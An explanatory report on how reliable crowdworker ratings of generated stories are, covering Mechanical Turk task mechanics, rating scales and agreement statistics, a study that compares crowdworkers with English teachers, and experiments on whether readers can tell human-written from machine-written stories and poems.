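# How reliable are crowdworker ratings of generated stories and other open-ended text?

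## What is a crowd rating, and how is it collected?

A crowd rating is a judgement that a person makes online, for a small fee, about something a researcher or company wants assessed, such as a photograph or a search result. This report covers ratings of open-ended text, such as stories, poems, jokes and other writing that has many acceptable versions and no answer key. Researchers who build story-writing programs use crowd ratings to compare how well the programs write, and AI developers use similar judgements to train their models.

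The raters are crowdworkers, who take on small tasks one at a time and usually stay anonymous to whoever pays them. They find the work on a crowd platform, a marketplace where people post tasks. Most research on rating generated stories used Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon closed on 30 September 2026. Prolific, a rival that is still running, works in a broadly similar way.

### Posting a task and getting paid

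A person, business or organisation that posted work on Mechanical Turk was called a "requester" (Pew Research Center, 2016). The requester wrote the instructions, decided how many workers should do each task and set the price. Amazon called each self-contained job, such as labelling a photo or rating a story, a Human Intelligence Task (HIT).

According to Amazon's *FAQs*, a worker browsed a list of available tasks, clicked "Accept & Work", did the task before a timer ran out and submitted it. The requester then had 30 days to approve or reject the work, and the worker was paid only if the requester approved it. Amazon took no part in that decision. If the requester did nothing, the system approved the work, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026) on the closure. On top of the worker's pay, the requester owed Amazon a 20% fee, and Amazon's *Pricing* lists a further 20% for any task assigned to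 ten or more workers.

Workers were paid by the task, so their hourly wage depended on their speed. Dynamo's *Guidelines for Academic Requesters*, which came out of an online forum for Mechanical Turk workers, warn researchers that workers choose tasks by expected earnings. If a task takes longer than the requester promised, some will rush to finish in the promised time.

Requesters used a worker's approval rate as a rough measure of trustworthiness. The rate is the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters approved, so someone with 970 approvals out of 1,000 submissions has a rate of 97%. According to Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* documentation, the system gave anyone with fewer than 100 submissions a rate of 100%. A newcomer therefore passed a 99% threshold unless the requester also demanded a minimum number of approved tasks. Requesters could also filter by country or admit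 only "Masters", an elite group that Amazon picked with a statistical model.

### One story, three workers, one number

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used Mechanical Turk for this purpose, and then copied the most common set-up in their own experiments. Their set-up is a good guide to what a crowd rating of a story usually involved.

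The process starts with a prompt, a one-line premise from a Reddit forum where people write stories to order. In one prompt, ten legendary dentists review every toothpaste, and "you" are the tenth, on the run from the other nine. A language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives) then writes a story based on the prompt. The researchers used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with extra training on stories from the same forum. They cut the story at the end of a sentence so that it had no more than 150 words. The worker therefore rates the opening of a story, which the questions call a "story fragment".

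The worker answers four questions on a scale from 1 ("lowest") to 5 ("highest"): how grammatical the text is, how well its sentences fit together (coherence), how enjoyable it is (likability), and how relevant it is to the prompt. The points between 1 and 5 have no labels, as in 19 of the 24 surveyed papers that used a five-point scale.

Three workers rate each story, again the most common choice in the survey, and the researchers average their answers. They then average across 200 stories to get the model's score on each question. At 20 cents each, the 600 ratings cost $120, and Amazon's fee brings the total to $144. Karpinska and colleagues estimated that rating a story takes 50 to 55 seconds, which makes the pay roughly $14 an hour.

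*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (Chhun, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) collected ratings of 1,056 stories. Each of 96 prompts had one story by a person and ten by different programs. Workers answered six questions instead of four, and saw the human story next to the one they were rating. One prompt describes an afterlife in which you, a former exterminator, must fight every creature you ever killed. These are the marks for three of the stories on two of the questions, along with a score from BLEU, an automatic measure.

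| Story | Relevance, three workers | Average | Coherence, three workers | Average | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5, 2, 4 | 3.67 | 5, 2, 4 | 3.67 | 1.00 |
| Generated story 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 4, 2, 3 | 3.00 | 0.01 |
| Generated story 2 | 5, 3, 3 | 3.67 | 5, 2, 4 | 3.67 | 0.01 |

The second generated story, which drifts within a few sentences to an unconscious young man on a floor, ties with the human one on both counts. Over all six questions it scores slightly higher, 3.17 to 3.00. Yet across the whole collection the human stories averaged 3.76, and those from the best program, a version of GPT-2, averaged only 2.73. So three workers' ratings of a single story are very unreliable, and any trust in the method has to rest on averages over many stories.

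### Why word counts will not do

Crowd ratings would be unnecessary if a program could do the scoring. BLEU, a metric devised for machine translation, measures how many words and short runs of words a text shares with a human-written reference. This makes some sense for translation, because two good translations of a sentence tend to share a lot of vocabulary. But two good stories about an exterminator in the afterlife can share almost none. There is no "golden answer" to what a good story is, as *Open-world Story Generation with Structured Knowledge Enhancement* (2022) puts it, and perhaps infinitely many narratives would do.

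In the table above, both generated stories have a BLEU score of 0.01, but the workers' average ratings over the six questions differ by a full point (2.17 and 3.17). *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022), a survey of two decades of work on evaluating generated text, concludes that comparison with a reference becomes less reliable as the task becomes more open-ended.

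Chhun and colleagues tested 72 automatic measures against their workers' scores. Most correlated weakly or moderately (below 0.5) with the ratings of individual stories, but between 0.4 and 0.7 when the measures ranked whole programs. Other measures did better than BLEU at both tasks. Newer measures that learn from human ratings do better still, according to *What Makes a Good Story and How Can We Measure It?* (2024). They still depend on people, though, because they learn from human ratings and researchers check them against those ratings. If the ratings are poor, the measures will be too.

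### Scales and pairs

Rating scales are the usual method. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count in which 56% of studies of generated text used them. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, where the rater reads two texts and picks the better one.

Scores on a scale are hard to compare because raters can differ in calibration, their sense of what each point means. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) examine the problems with averaging such scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, one rater may give only scores from 0 to 10 and another only scores from 90 to 100. Even if both rank the texts identically, a text's average score depends mostly on who rated it. In translation, researchers can fix the ends of the scale by showing every rater a perfect example and a hopeless one, but with stories nobody can say what the perfect example would be.

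Even one perfectly consistent rater can give misleading ratings. Suppose she values texts on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 but has to report a whole number, and always rounds up. Program X writes two stories that she values at 3.0 each. Program Y writes one that she values at 2.1 and one at 3.1. She prefers X on average, 3.0 to 2.6. But she reports 3 and 3 for X, and 3 and 4 for Y, so Y gets the higher average rating, 3.5 to 3.0. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such reversals can happen only when the programs differ in quality by less than one point on the scale. Programs being compared are usually that close, since a new program is usually a small improvement on the last.

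Pairwise comparison avoids these problems because the rater never has to hold a standard steady from one text to the next, an advantage that *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) stresses for judging chatbots. To turn choices into scores, researchers fit a statistical model, most often the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each program a strength s and assumes that

probability that X beats Y = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y)).

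If X wins 75 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate is that X's strength is three times Y's.

Pairwise comparisons also have drawbacks. They record which text won but not by how much, so a program that usually wins narrowly but occasionally produces something dreadful will look better than it should. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of texts. Chhun and colleagues had eleven stories per prompt, so comparing every pair would have taken 55 comparisons, against eleven ratings. They chose a scale because ordering so many systems would have been tedious.

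The evidence on whether scales or preferences work better is mixed. Gehrmann and colleagues report one line of studies that found scales unintuitive and low in agreement and recommended preferences instead, but also two studies in which scales and rankings put the systems in nearly the same order. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose replacing both. They have raters read several stories from each program and then estimate how likely they would be to prefer one program to the other. This method recovered all five results they expected in advance, while the five-point scale recovered two. The expected results were mainly that people would prefer stories from larger versions of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model). The finding is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption that readers do prefer the larger models' stories.

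### How far raters agree

If three workers give a story 5, 2 and 4, it is natural to ask how often raters agree at all. Counting matches is not enough, since people who press buttons at random will sometimes match. An agreement coefficient corrects for this. The simplest is Cohen's kappa, for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Zero means the raters agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Negative values mean they agree less than expected by chance.

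Suppose two workers each sort 100 stories into "coherent" and "not coherent". Each calls 80 of them coherent, and they give the same answer on 74. By chance alone, they would both say "coherent" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "not coherent" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each worker had split the stories evenly, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and the same 74 matches would have given a kappa of 0.48.

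Story studies more often report Krippendorff's alpha, which follows the same logic but handles three or more raters and missing answers, and can treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Chhun and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how reliable the average of the three workers' ratings is. Their values ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, which they describe as between "fair" and "moderate" and in line with earlier work. None of these statistics measures whether raters are right, since agreement can be high among workers who skim in the same way and low among careful readers who like different stories.

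Noise is rater error that averages out, as when one worker rates a story too high and another rates it too low. Bias is a tendency the raters share, such as a preference for longer texts, so adding more of the same raters does not remove it.

### What the ratings are for

The first use of crowd ratings is comparing systems. *Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods of choosing the next word to see which made GPT-2 write the best stories. Five Masters workers rated 200 stories per method from 1 to 5, for $2 a task, and the researchers used the median rating. The nine settings scored between 4.09 and 4.15, and the human-written stories scored 4.12. Taken at face value, GPT-2 wrote as well as people did. But Chhun and colleagues (2022), using human stories from the same Reddit collection, found that people scored a whole point higher than GPT-2.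 The two studies may have used different sizes of GPT-2, but that hardly seems enough to explain such different results, and the way each team collected its ratings is a likely cause.

The second use is training. People compare two outputs that a model has written for the same prompt and choose one, and their recorded choices are called preference data. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to score the chosen text higher than the rejected one, typically using the Bradley-Terry formula again. If two texts differ in score by r, the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−r)), which is 50% for a difference of 0 and about 88% for a difference of 2. Once the reward model predicts people's choices well enough, it can score any amount of new text without anyone reading it, and the developers adjust the original model to write whatever scores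 highest. Scattered mistakes in the preference data make the reward model less precise. A bias that raters share is worse, because the reward model learns to score it as quality and the original model then learns to write text that fits the bias.

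## What happened when crowdworkers and English teachers rated the same stories?

In 2021 Karpinska and colleagues had crowdworkers and English teachers rate the same 400 story openings, half written by people and half by GPT-2. The researchers concluded that the workers could not distinguish the human stories from the generated ones, while the teachers rated the human stories clearly higher. Other teachers have since given the same result. But the workers distinguished the stories somewhat better than the researchers concluded, and the two groups worked under different conditions, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the teachers' training.

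### How the study worked

The study used the usual set-up, with 200 prompts, three raters per story and ratings from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance and likability. For each prompt, the researchers added a Reddit user's story. They cut both these stories and GPT-2's to 150 words or fewer, so the two sets had almost the same average length.

Earlier studies had usually asked workers to rate only machine-generated stories. This study included human-written stories as a check, and the researchers expected them to score higher on average, except perhaps on likability, which is largely a matter of taste. This expectation was fairly safe for relevance, because GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt very quickly.

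The researchers recruited new workers for every experiment so that nobody rated the same story twice. They also posted every task on a weekday between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, to rule out effects of the time of day or the weekend. Because the workers were new each time, those who rated only GPT-2's stories had never seen the human-written ones.

### Four filters and three days

The first experiments used only the human stories. To test whether qualification filters (rules that admit only workers with a certain record or location) would improve the ratings, the researchers ran the task four times, with stricter rules each time. They repeated the strictest version on two more days. Finally, they ran it with workers who had equally good records but lived in countries where English is not the main language. The table gives the average scores, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets.

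| Workers | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.05 (0.08) | 3.92 (0.02) | 3.66 (0.13) | 3.64 (0.02) |
| Approval rate above 90% | 4.16 (0.07) | 4.07 (0.06) | 3.67 (0.07) | 3.68 (0.08) |
| Also 1,000 approved tasks | 3.91 (0.05) | 3.85 (0.08) | 3.60 (0.18) | 3.63 (0.07) |
| Also in an English-speaking country (day 1) | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
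| Same filters, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Same filters, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Same record, other countries | 3.82 (0.03) | 3.45 (−0.01) | 3.25 (0.03) | 3.32 (−0.09) |

Requiring workers to have a high approval rate and a long record made no clear difference. A 90% threshold excludes few people, because requesters seldom reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that about 95% of workers have an approval rate of 98% or higher.

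Location seemed to matter more, as alpha rose from 0.05 to 0.21 for grammar and from 0.18 to 0.27 for relevance when the researchers admitted only workers from five English-speaking countries. But when they repeated the same task on day 2, alpha fell to about zero on all four properties, then recovered on day 3. Alpha for grammar differed by 0.24 between two identical runs, more than the gain from any filter, so running each filter once isn't enough to tell which filters work. This variation can't explain one difference by location, though, because workers from other countries gave the stories 3.45 for coherence, well below the lowest score on any of the three days (3.92).

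The averages also changed between days. Average relevance was 3.71, 3.71 and 3.46, and average likability was 3.37, 3.73 and 3.42. These changes would be surprisingly large if the 600 ratings in each run were independent. Relevance ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2, so the average of 600 independent ratings should have a standard error of about 1.2 / √600, or 0.05, and the difference between two such averages should have a standard error of about 0.07. The actual changes were up to 0.25 for relevance and 0.36 for likability.

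The likely explanation is that the ratings were not independent. A very few workers rated more than half of the stories, while most rated only one or two, so each day's average depended heavily on who those few were. Posting more stories would not fix this if the same few workers rated most of them.

Even the highest alphas in the table are low. All three workers gave a story the same mark between 3% and 18% of the time, depending on the run and the property. Three people choosing marks at random would all choose the same one 4% of the time.

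### How long the workers spent

Mechanical Turk's recorded task times were misleading because some workers accepted several tasks at once, opened them in separate tabs and did them one after another while the clock ran on all of them. Karpinska and colleagues instead measured the time between one submission and the same worker's next. For one worker, Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story, but the real average was 22 seconds and the median was 13.

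A rater who reads a 130-word story in 13 seconds is reading 600 words a minute and has no time left to answer four questions. The fastest teacher took about four times as long.

The researchers then discarded the ratings of every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds, which they considered a low bar. This removed 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. (The 42% is a share of workers in their introduction but a share of ratings in their description of the method. The two can differ a lot when a few workers submit most of the ratings.) Stricter entry rules barely helped. When they admitted only workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, they still had to discard 35%.

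On day 2, removing the hurried ratings raised the average coherence score for the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33 and the grammar score from 3.86 to 4.04, while relevance and likability hardly changed. So the hurried ratings that day biased the coherence score downward by 0.41, rather than only adding noise.

Average time per story is a poor measure of how carefully people rated, even after the correction for overlapping tasks. The researchers calculated that the day 1 workers averaged 135 seconds per human-written story, almost twice the teachers' 70 seconds. A few people who leave a task open for a long time can raise the average even when many others rush, so the researchers used medians for their cut-off.

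### GPT-2's stories, alone and side by side

New workers, with all the filters in place, then rated GPT-2's stories on their own. They gave 3.94 for grammar, 3.82 for coherence, 3.44 for relevance and 3.42 for likability. These scores are close to those for the human stories, which varied by day. GPT-2 nearly matched the human stories' day 3 score for relevance (3.44 to 3.46) and equalled their day 3 score for likability (3.42 each). It scored slightly higher than the human stories did for grammar on day 2 (3.94 to 3.86). A researcher who ran the study only once could have reported that GPT-2 equalled human writers on any one of the four properties, depending on the day.

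Workers still detected some differences between the human and GPT-2 stories, so the claim that they could not tell them apart is too strong. The paper's appendix reports significance tests, which check whether a difference is larger than chance would normally produce. Human stories scored significantly higher on coherence and relevance on day 1, on relevance and likability on day 2, and on coherence alone on day 3. GPT-2 never scored significantly higher on any of these days. But the gaps were small (at most 0.31 of a point) and did not appear on the same properties each day.

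Those tests also overstate the strength of the evidence because they treat the 1,200 ratings in each comparison as independent, and the swings between days suggest they were not.

The same data can even produce the opposite result. Workers outside the English-speaking countries gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence, while workers inside them gave GPT-2's stories 3.82. A significance test on these two sets of ratings strongly favours GPT-2, but the difference is probably due to who did the rating.

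Karpinska and colleagues suspected that the problem was calibration. Workers who see only incoherent stories may start to grade generously, and those who see only coherent ones may grade more harshly. So they ran the task again with both stories for a prompt on the same page, and asked workers to rate each one.

This time, human stories scored clearly higher than GPT-2's for coherence (3.83 vs. 3.39), relevance (3.49 vs. 2.70) and likability (3.48 vs. 2.99). Grammar scores were nearly equal, at 3.83 and 3.82, which is reasonable because GPT-2 rarely makes grammatical mistakes. Most of the change came from lower scores for GPT-2, whose relevance score was 0.74 lower than when workers saw its stories alone.

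Showing the stories together did not improve agreement between workers. Alpha for relevance was 0.20 on the human stories and 0.06 on GPT-2's, and for the other properties it was between −0.04 and 0.13. The averages over 200 stories became more informative, but three workers' ratings of any single story remained very noisy.

### Three teachers, then three more

The researchers recruited three English teachers through their own contacts. Each had a degree or a recognised certificate in teaching English as a second language. The teachers used the same interface as the workers. They rated the 200 human stories first and GPT-2's stories a week later, and nobody told them that a machine had written the second set.

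The teachers rated the human stories above GPT-2's on coherence (4.38 to 3.73), relevance (3.82 to 2.54) and likability (3.69 to 2.96). Their grammar ratings were about the same, at 4.56 for GPT-2 and 4.50 for the human writers. The 1.28-point gap on relevance was far larger than any gap in the crowdworkers' ratings.

The teachers did not agree with each other much more than the workers did. On the human stories, their alphas for grammar, coherence and relevance were 0.19, 0.14 and 0.25, against 0.21, 0.14 and 0.27 for the day 1 workers. On likability, the teachers' alpha was about zero. The teachers did match exactly more often, with all three giving the same grammar mark to 35.5% of the human stories, against 15.5% for the workers. But they gave mostly high marks for grammar, so they would often have matched by chance, which alpha corrects for.

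The teachers agreed with one another much more than the workers did on only one property, the relevance of GPT-2's stories, where their alpha was 0.54 and the workers' was 0.10. This makes sense, since a story that strays from its prompt is easy to spot if you read it. In interviews, the teachers said relevance was the easiest property to judge in GPT-2's stories. Coherence was the hardest, because they assumed a person had written the stories and kept trying to work out what the author meant. They spent 87 seconds on each of GPT-2's stories, compared with 70 on each human-written one.

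The teachers said they needed to rate 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled. Most workers rated only one or two. The teachers also had to reset their standards when they moved on to GPT-2's stories, and said seeing both kinds together would have made this easier.

Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 cases on which they had disagreed most (the researchers left out likability). They first rated each story again without seeing their old marks. In about 20% of cases, a teacher disagreed with their own earlier mark, which they called an honest mistake. After discussing the remaining disagreements, they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Some of the disputes came from gaps in background knowledge, and others from questions the instructions had left open, such as whether slang that suits the prompt counts as bad grammar. One teacher may sometimes have given way to the other,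 so the 80% consensus doesn't show that their independent marks were reliable. The reasons for the disputes do suggest that clearer instructions could have removed some of the disagreement.

Karpinska and colleagues repeated the experiment with three certified teachers hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork. These teachers again scored human stories significantly higher on coherence, relevance and likability. Their exact scores are uncertain because two tables in the appendix give different averages for relevance and likability. The gap on relevance is 1.23 in one table and 1.00 in the other, and the gap on likability is 0.34 or 0.40. The researchers report that these teachers agreed with one another more than the first group did, but only five of their eight alphas were higher. On the relevance of GPT-2's stories, their alpha was 0.25, less than half the first group's.

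Karpinska and colleagues cite the wrong figures when they write that the teachers gave GPT-2's stories lower scores than the workers did. The workers' scores they cite, 4.11 for coherence, 3.71 for relevance and 3.37 for likability, are the day 1 scores for the human stories. The workers gave GPT-2's stories 3.82, 3.44 and 3.42. With the correct figures, the teachers' scores are still lower by 0.90 on relevance and 0.46 on likability, but the difference on coherence shrinks from 0.38 to 0.09.

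The Upwork teachers' ratings further weaken the claim that teachers are simply harsher on machine writing. They gave GPT-2's stories higher scores than the workers did on grammar (4.25 to 3.94), coherence (3.99 to 3.82) and likability, and lower scores only on relevance. Both groups of teachers, however generous their scores were overall, rated human-written and GPT-2 stories clearly differently.

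### What each group cost

The researchers compared the price of having three people rate 200 stories:

- **Crowdworkers, $144.** That covers 600 ratings and Amazon's fee.
- **Teachers they knew, $187.50.** Each teacher earned $125 for all 400 stories, so three cost $375, and half of that covers 200 stories.
- **Teachers from Upwork, $262.50.** Each earned $175 for all 400 stories, which makes $525 in total.

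This comes to 24 cents per rating for a worker, 31 cents for a teacher from the researchers' own network and 44 cents for a teacher from Upwork. Workers are cheapest if every rating is usable. But if a researcher pays for all 600 ratings and then discards 42% of them as too fast, the remaining 348 cost 41 cents each. At that rate, 600 usable ratings would cost about $248, more than the first group of teachers and only slightly less than the second.

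Rating the two sets of stories side by side cost less than rating them separately. Workers earned $0.35 per pair of stories, so three ratings of all 200 pairs cost $252 with the fee. Separate tasks for the same 400 stories would have cost $288, and this evidence suggests they would have produced worse information.

The teachers' prices are less certain than the workers'. They leave out the discussion meetings and the time researchers spend finding and briefing people. The first group also came through personal contacts, which not every lab has. The Upwork experiment took about a week, including the break between the two sets. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid more, giving three Upwork teachers $140 each per 200 stories, or 70 cents per rating.

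### Training, or having seen both kinds of story?

The teachers' larger gaps could have come from their professional training or from having human stories to compare with GPT-2's. The same three teachers rated both sets, and they had already read 200 human stories when they reached GPT-2's. The workers who rated GPT-2's stories alone had no human stories to compare them with.

Several other studies help separate the two. The table below shows how far the human stories outscored GPT-2's in each version of the experiment. A negative number means GPT-2 scored higher.

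| Raters | What each rater saw | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, day 1 | One kind only | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| Workers, day 2 | One kind only | −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Workers, day 3 | One kind only | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Workers | Both, side by side | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers, own network | Human first, GPT-2 a week later | −0.06 | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |
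| Teachers, Upwork | Human first, GPT-2 days later | 0.03 | 0.56 | 1.00 or 1.23 | 0.34 or 0.40 |
| Teachers, Chiang and Lee | GPT-2 first, then human | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.19 |
| Teachers, Chiang and Lee | Both, in random order | 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.34 | 0.57 |

The order in which the teachers read the stories does not explain their result. The first teachers read GPT-2's stories second, and might have marked them down because they were tired or had human writing fresh in their minds. Chiang and Lee tested this while studying whether a language model could replace human raters. They repeated the experiment with their own 200 prompts and a newly trained GPT-2, and their teachers read GPT-2's stories first and the human ones straight afterwards. When reviewers asked why they had not mixed the two kinds, they hired three more teachers and shuffled all 400 stories. Both times, the teachers rated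 the human stories well above GPT-2's on coherence, relevance and likability.

The four groups, twelve teachers in all, had the same overall result. But every teacher read both kinds of story rather than GPT-2's alone, so these experiments can't show that a teacher would do better than a worker under the conditions the first workers faced.

Crowdworkers' ratings suggest that seeing both human and GPT-2 stories matters a great deal. When workers who had passed the same filters as before saw the two side by side, the gaps between their ratings were 62% to 68% as large as the first teachers' gaps on coherence, relevance and likability. Seeing two stories on one page may have led workers to exaggerate the difference somewhat. But the teachers, who read the stories one at a time, reported even larger gaps, so the workers were probably not inventing the difference.

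Crowdworkers have also distinguished human from machine stories in other studies that let them compare the two. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky gave each of 90 crowdworkers stories by a person and by four sizes of GPT-3. On a five-point scale, the human stories scored 0.82 points higher than those by the smallest GPT-3, which they describe as not much larger than GPT-2. The one-point gap that Chhun and colleagues found between people and GPT-2 also came from workers who could compare the two.

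Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023), in *The Next Chapter*, had Mechanical Turk workers rate stories written for prompts from the same Reddit collection. The human stories scored 4.22 for coherence, while those from three programs built on BART, a language model from about the same time as GPT-2, scored between 2.63 and 3.08. They also had in-house judges rate stories, and report that the two groups gave consistent results. The sample was small, with 20 prompts from each collection, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that crowdworkers can't tell human stories from generated ones.

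Any advantage the teachers still have could come from training or simply from paying attention. On day 2, after the researchers dropped workers with median times under 40 seconds, the remaining workers gave human stories nearly the same average scores as the teachers did for coherence (4.33 against the teachers' 4.38), relevance (3.74 against 3.82) and likability (3.67 against 3.69). The two groups still differed much only on grammar, where the workers averaged 4.04 and the teachers 4.50.

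Karpinska and colleagues do not report the same calculation for GPT-2's stories, so it is unclear whether workers who took their time would also have given those stories lower scores without a human story for comparison. Separating the effect of comparison from that of training would take two more groups: teachers who see only GPT-2's stories, and careful workers who rate several hundred stories of both kinds. If the teachers' scores for GPT-2 rose to the workers' level, most of the teachers' advantage would have come from comparison. If the workers still reported smaller gaps between human and GPT-2 stories than the teachers did, even after hundreds of stories, training would be the better explanation.

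## Can crowdworkers tell whether a person or a machine wrote a text?

Karpinska and colleagues concluded that workers could not distinguish human stories from GPT-2's, but they inferred this from quality ratings and never asked workers whether a person or a machine wrote each story. Because that question has a correct answer, researchers can measure how often raters get it right. If people wrote half the texts, random guessing would be right about half the time.

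Since GPT-3, most untrained readers have judged close to 50% of texts correctly. A few people who use chatbots heavily for writing get nearly every text right, so the text often contains clues that a reader can learn to recognize.

### The test on Mechanical Turk

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 workers to rate five passages each on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated" and to explain their answers. Workers had to be in the United States and have an approval rate over 95% and more than 1,000 approved tasks. The job paid $1.25, an estimated $10 an hour.

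Each worker saw one kind of text (stories, local news or recipes), some written by people and some by one model (GPT-2 or the much larger GPT-3). This made six groups of 130 workers. The researchers cut every passage at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. The stories all began "Once upon a time", and the human-written ones came from Reddit.

Workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time when it was GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. The researchers recruited both groups of workers in the same way and took the human texts from the same set, so accuracy probably fell because GPT-3 wrote better, rather than because the workers were more careless.

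The workers answered "human" for about two thirds of the texts in the GPT-3 groups. They judged 64% of GPT-3's stories to be human-written, and the published figures imply that they judged about 60% of the human stories the same way. That small difference could easily be chance, so their answers had little to do with who wrote the story.

Workers were almost equally confident with GPT-2 and GPT-3, choosing one of the two "definitely" answers about half the time for each. They hardly agreed with one another, as Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.10 for GPT-2 and between 0.00 and 0.05 for GPT-3.

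Five texts per person are enough to estimate a crowd's average accuracy, but too few to identify its skilled workers. Someone who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four of the five right, so about 24 of every 130 guessers would score that high by luck. A few skilled workers could have been among the high scorers without being noticed.

### What the workers looked at

Clark and colleagues labeled the reasons workers gave in 150 randomly chosen answers from the GPT-3 groups. Of these labels, 47% concerned form (such as spelling, grammar and style), 25% concerned content, and 28% concerned what the worker believed machines could do.

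Workers could not reliably identify GPT-3's text by its form because it was already fluent and grammatical. Some treated spelling mistakes, formality or clarity as signs of a person, while others treated the same features as signs of a machine. One worker wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer". Another thought a machine would not understand a pirate who wanted to be home with his wife and son, but GPT-3 had written the text about him.

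The wording of the task may have led workers to focus on form. Workers who chose "definitely human-written" had to say why, while everyone else had to say what they would change to make the text seem more human. Fixing the grammar is an easy answer to the second question.

### Three kinds of brief training

The researchers then tried to improve the guesses with a short lesson before the task. They recruited 1,170 new workers, again 130 per group, and used the same texts from people and GPT-3.

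- **Instructions.** Workers read that repetition and factual errors could be useful clues, and that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
- **Examples.** Workers guessed the author of three practice texts. After each guess, they saw the right answer and a short explanation.
- **Comparison.** Workers saw the same three texts, each next to one from the opposite source with the same opening, and picked the machine's.

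| | No training, GPT-2 | No training, GPT-3 | Instructions, GPT-3 | Examples, GPT-3 | Comparison, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% | 50% | 57% | 56% |
| News | 57% | 51% | 56% | 53% | 52% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 51% |
| All | 58% | 50% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
| Pay for the task | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.75 | $2.25 |

Only the examples produced a significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for any single kind of text. The examples also changed what workers paid attention to. The share of workers' reasons that were about content doubled to 50%, and reasons about what machines can do became less common.

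The examples also raised workers' confidence more than their accuracy. For news, accuracy rose by two points, while the share of "definitely" answers rose from 52% to 66%. Judging the training by workers' confidence would therefore have overstated its benefit.

Longer preparation might help more. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier study in which trained raters detected text from a version of GPT-2 71.4% of the time, although they warn that the comparison is loose because the texts and raters differed.

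### Poems and a misleading clue

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, told readers a poet's name and showed them five of that poet's poems and five imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. The ten poets ranged from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. The researchers used the first five poems ChatGPT produced for each poet, without choosing the best. According to Smithsonian magazine, 1,634 people took part.

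*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of book reviews that accuse authors of using AI, reports that crowdworkers guessed correctly whether a person or a machine wrote a poem 46.6% of the time. With over 16,000 guesses, a result that far below 50% is unlikely to be chance. The crowdworkers must have noticed some difference between the two kinds of poem and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

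Readers probably judged by how easy the poem was to follow. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, reports that readers complained more often that the human poems did not make sense. In a second experiment, other readers rated the poems on 14 qualities and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. Porter and Machery's explanation is that the machine's poems are simpler and convey a mood or theme more directly. Readers who expect the human poem to be the one that makes sense will therefore often be wrong.

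Davis, a computer scientist, showed that the poems were quite easy to tell apart by form. His rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. The rule correctly classified 88% of ChatGPT's poems and 88% of the human ones. He left out one ChatGPT poem that was meant to imitate Chaucer but quoted the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

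Davis devised the rule after studying these same poems, so it would probably be less accurate on new ones. He also tried it on an anthology of 702 poems, where it was right 85% of the time, but that only tests how often it mistakes a person's poem for a machine's. Still, this simple rule did far better than the readers, so the poems did differ in ways the readers could have used to tell them apart.

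Davis thinks readers would score very high if they first saw five poems of each kind. Nobody has tested this on his poems, and workers who saw three examples in Clark and colleagues' study reached only 55% accuracy. But ChatGPT's verse had a much more obvious pattern than GPT-3's prose, so examples may well help more with the poems.

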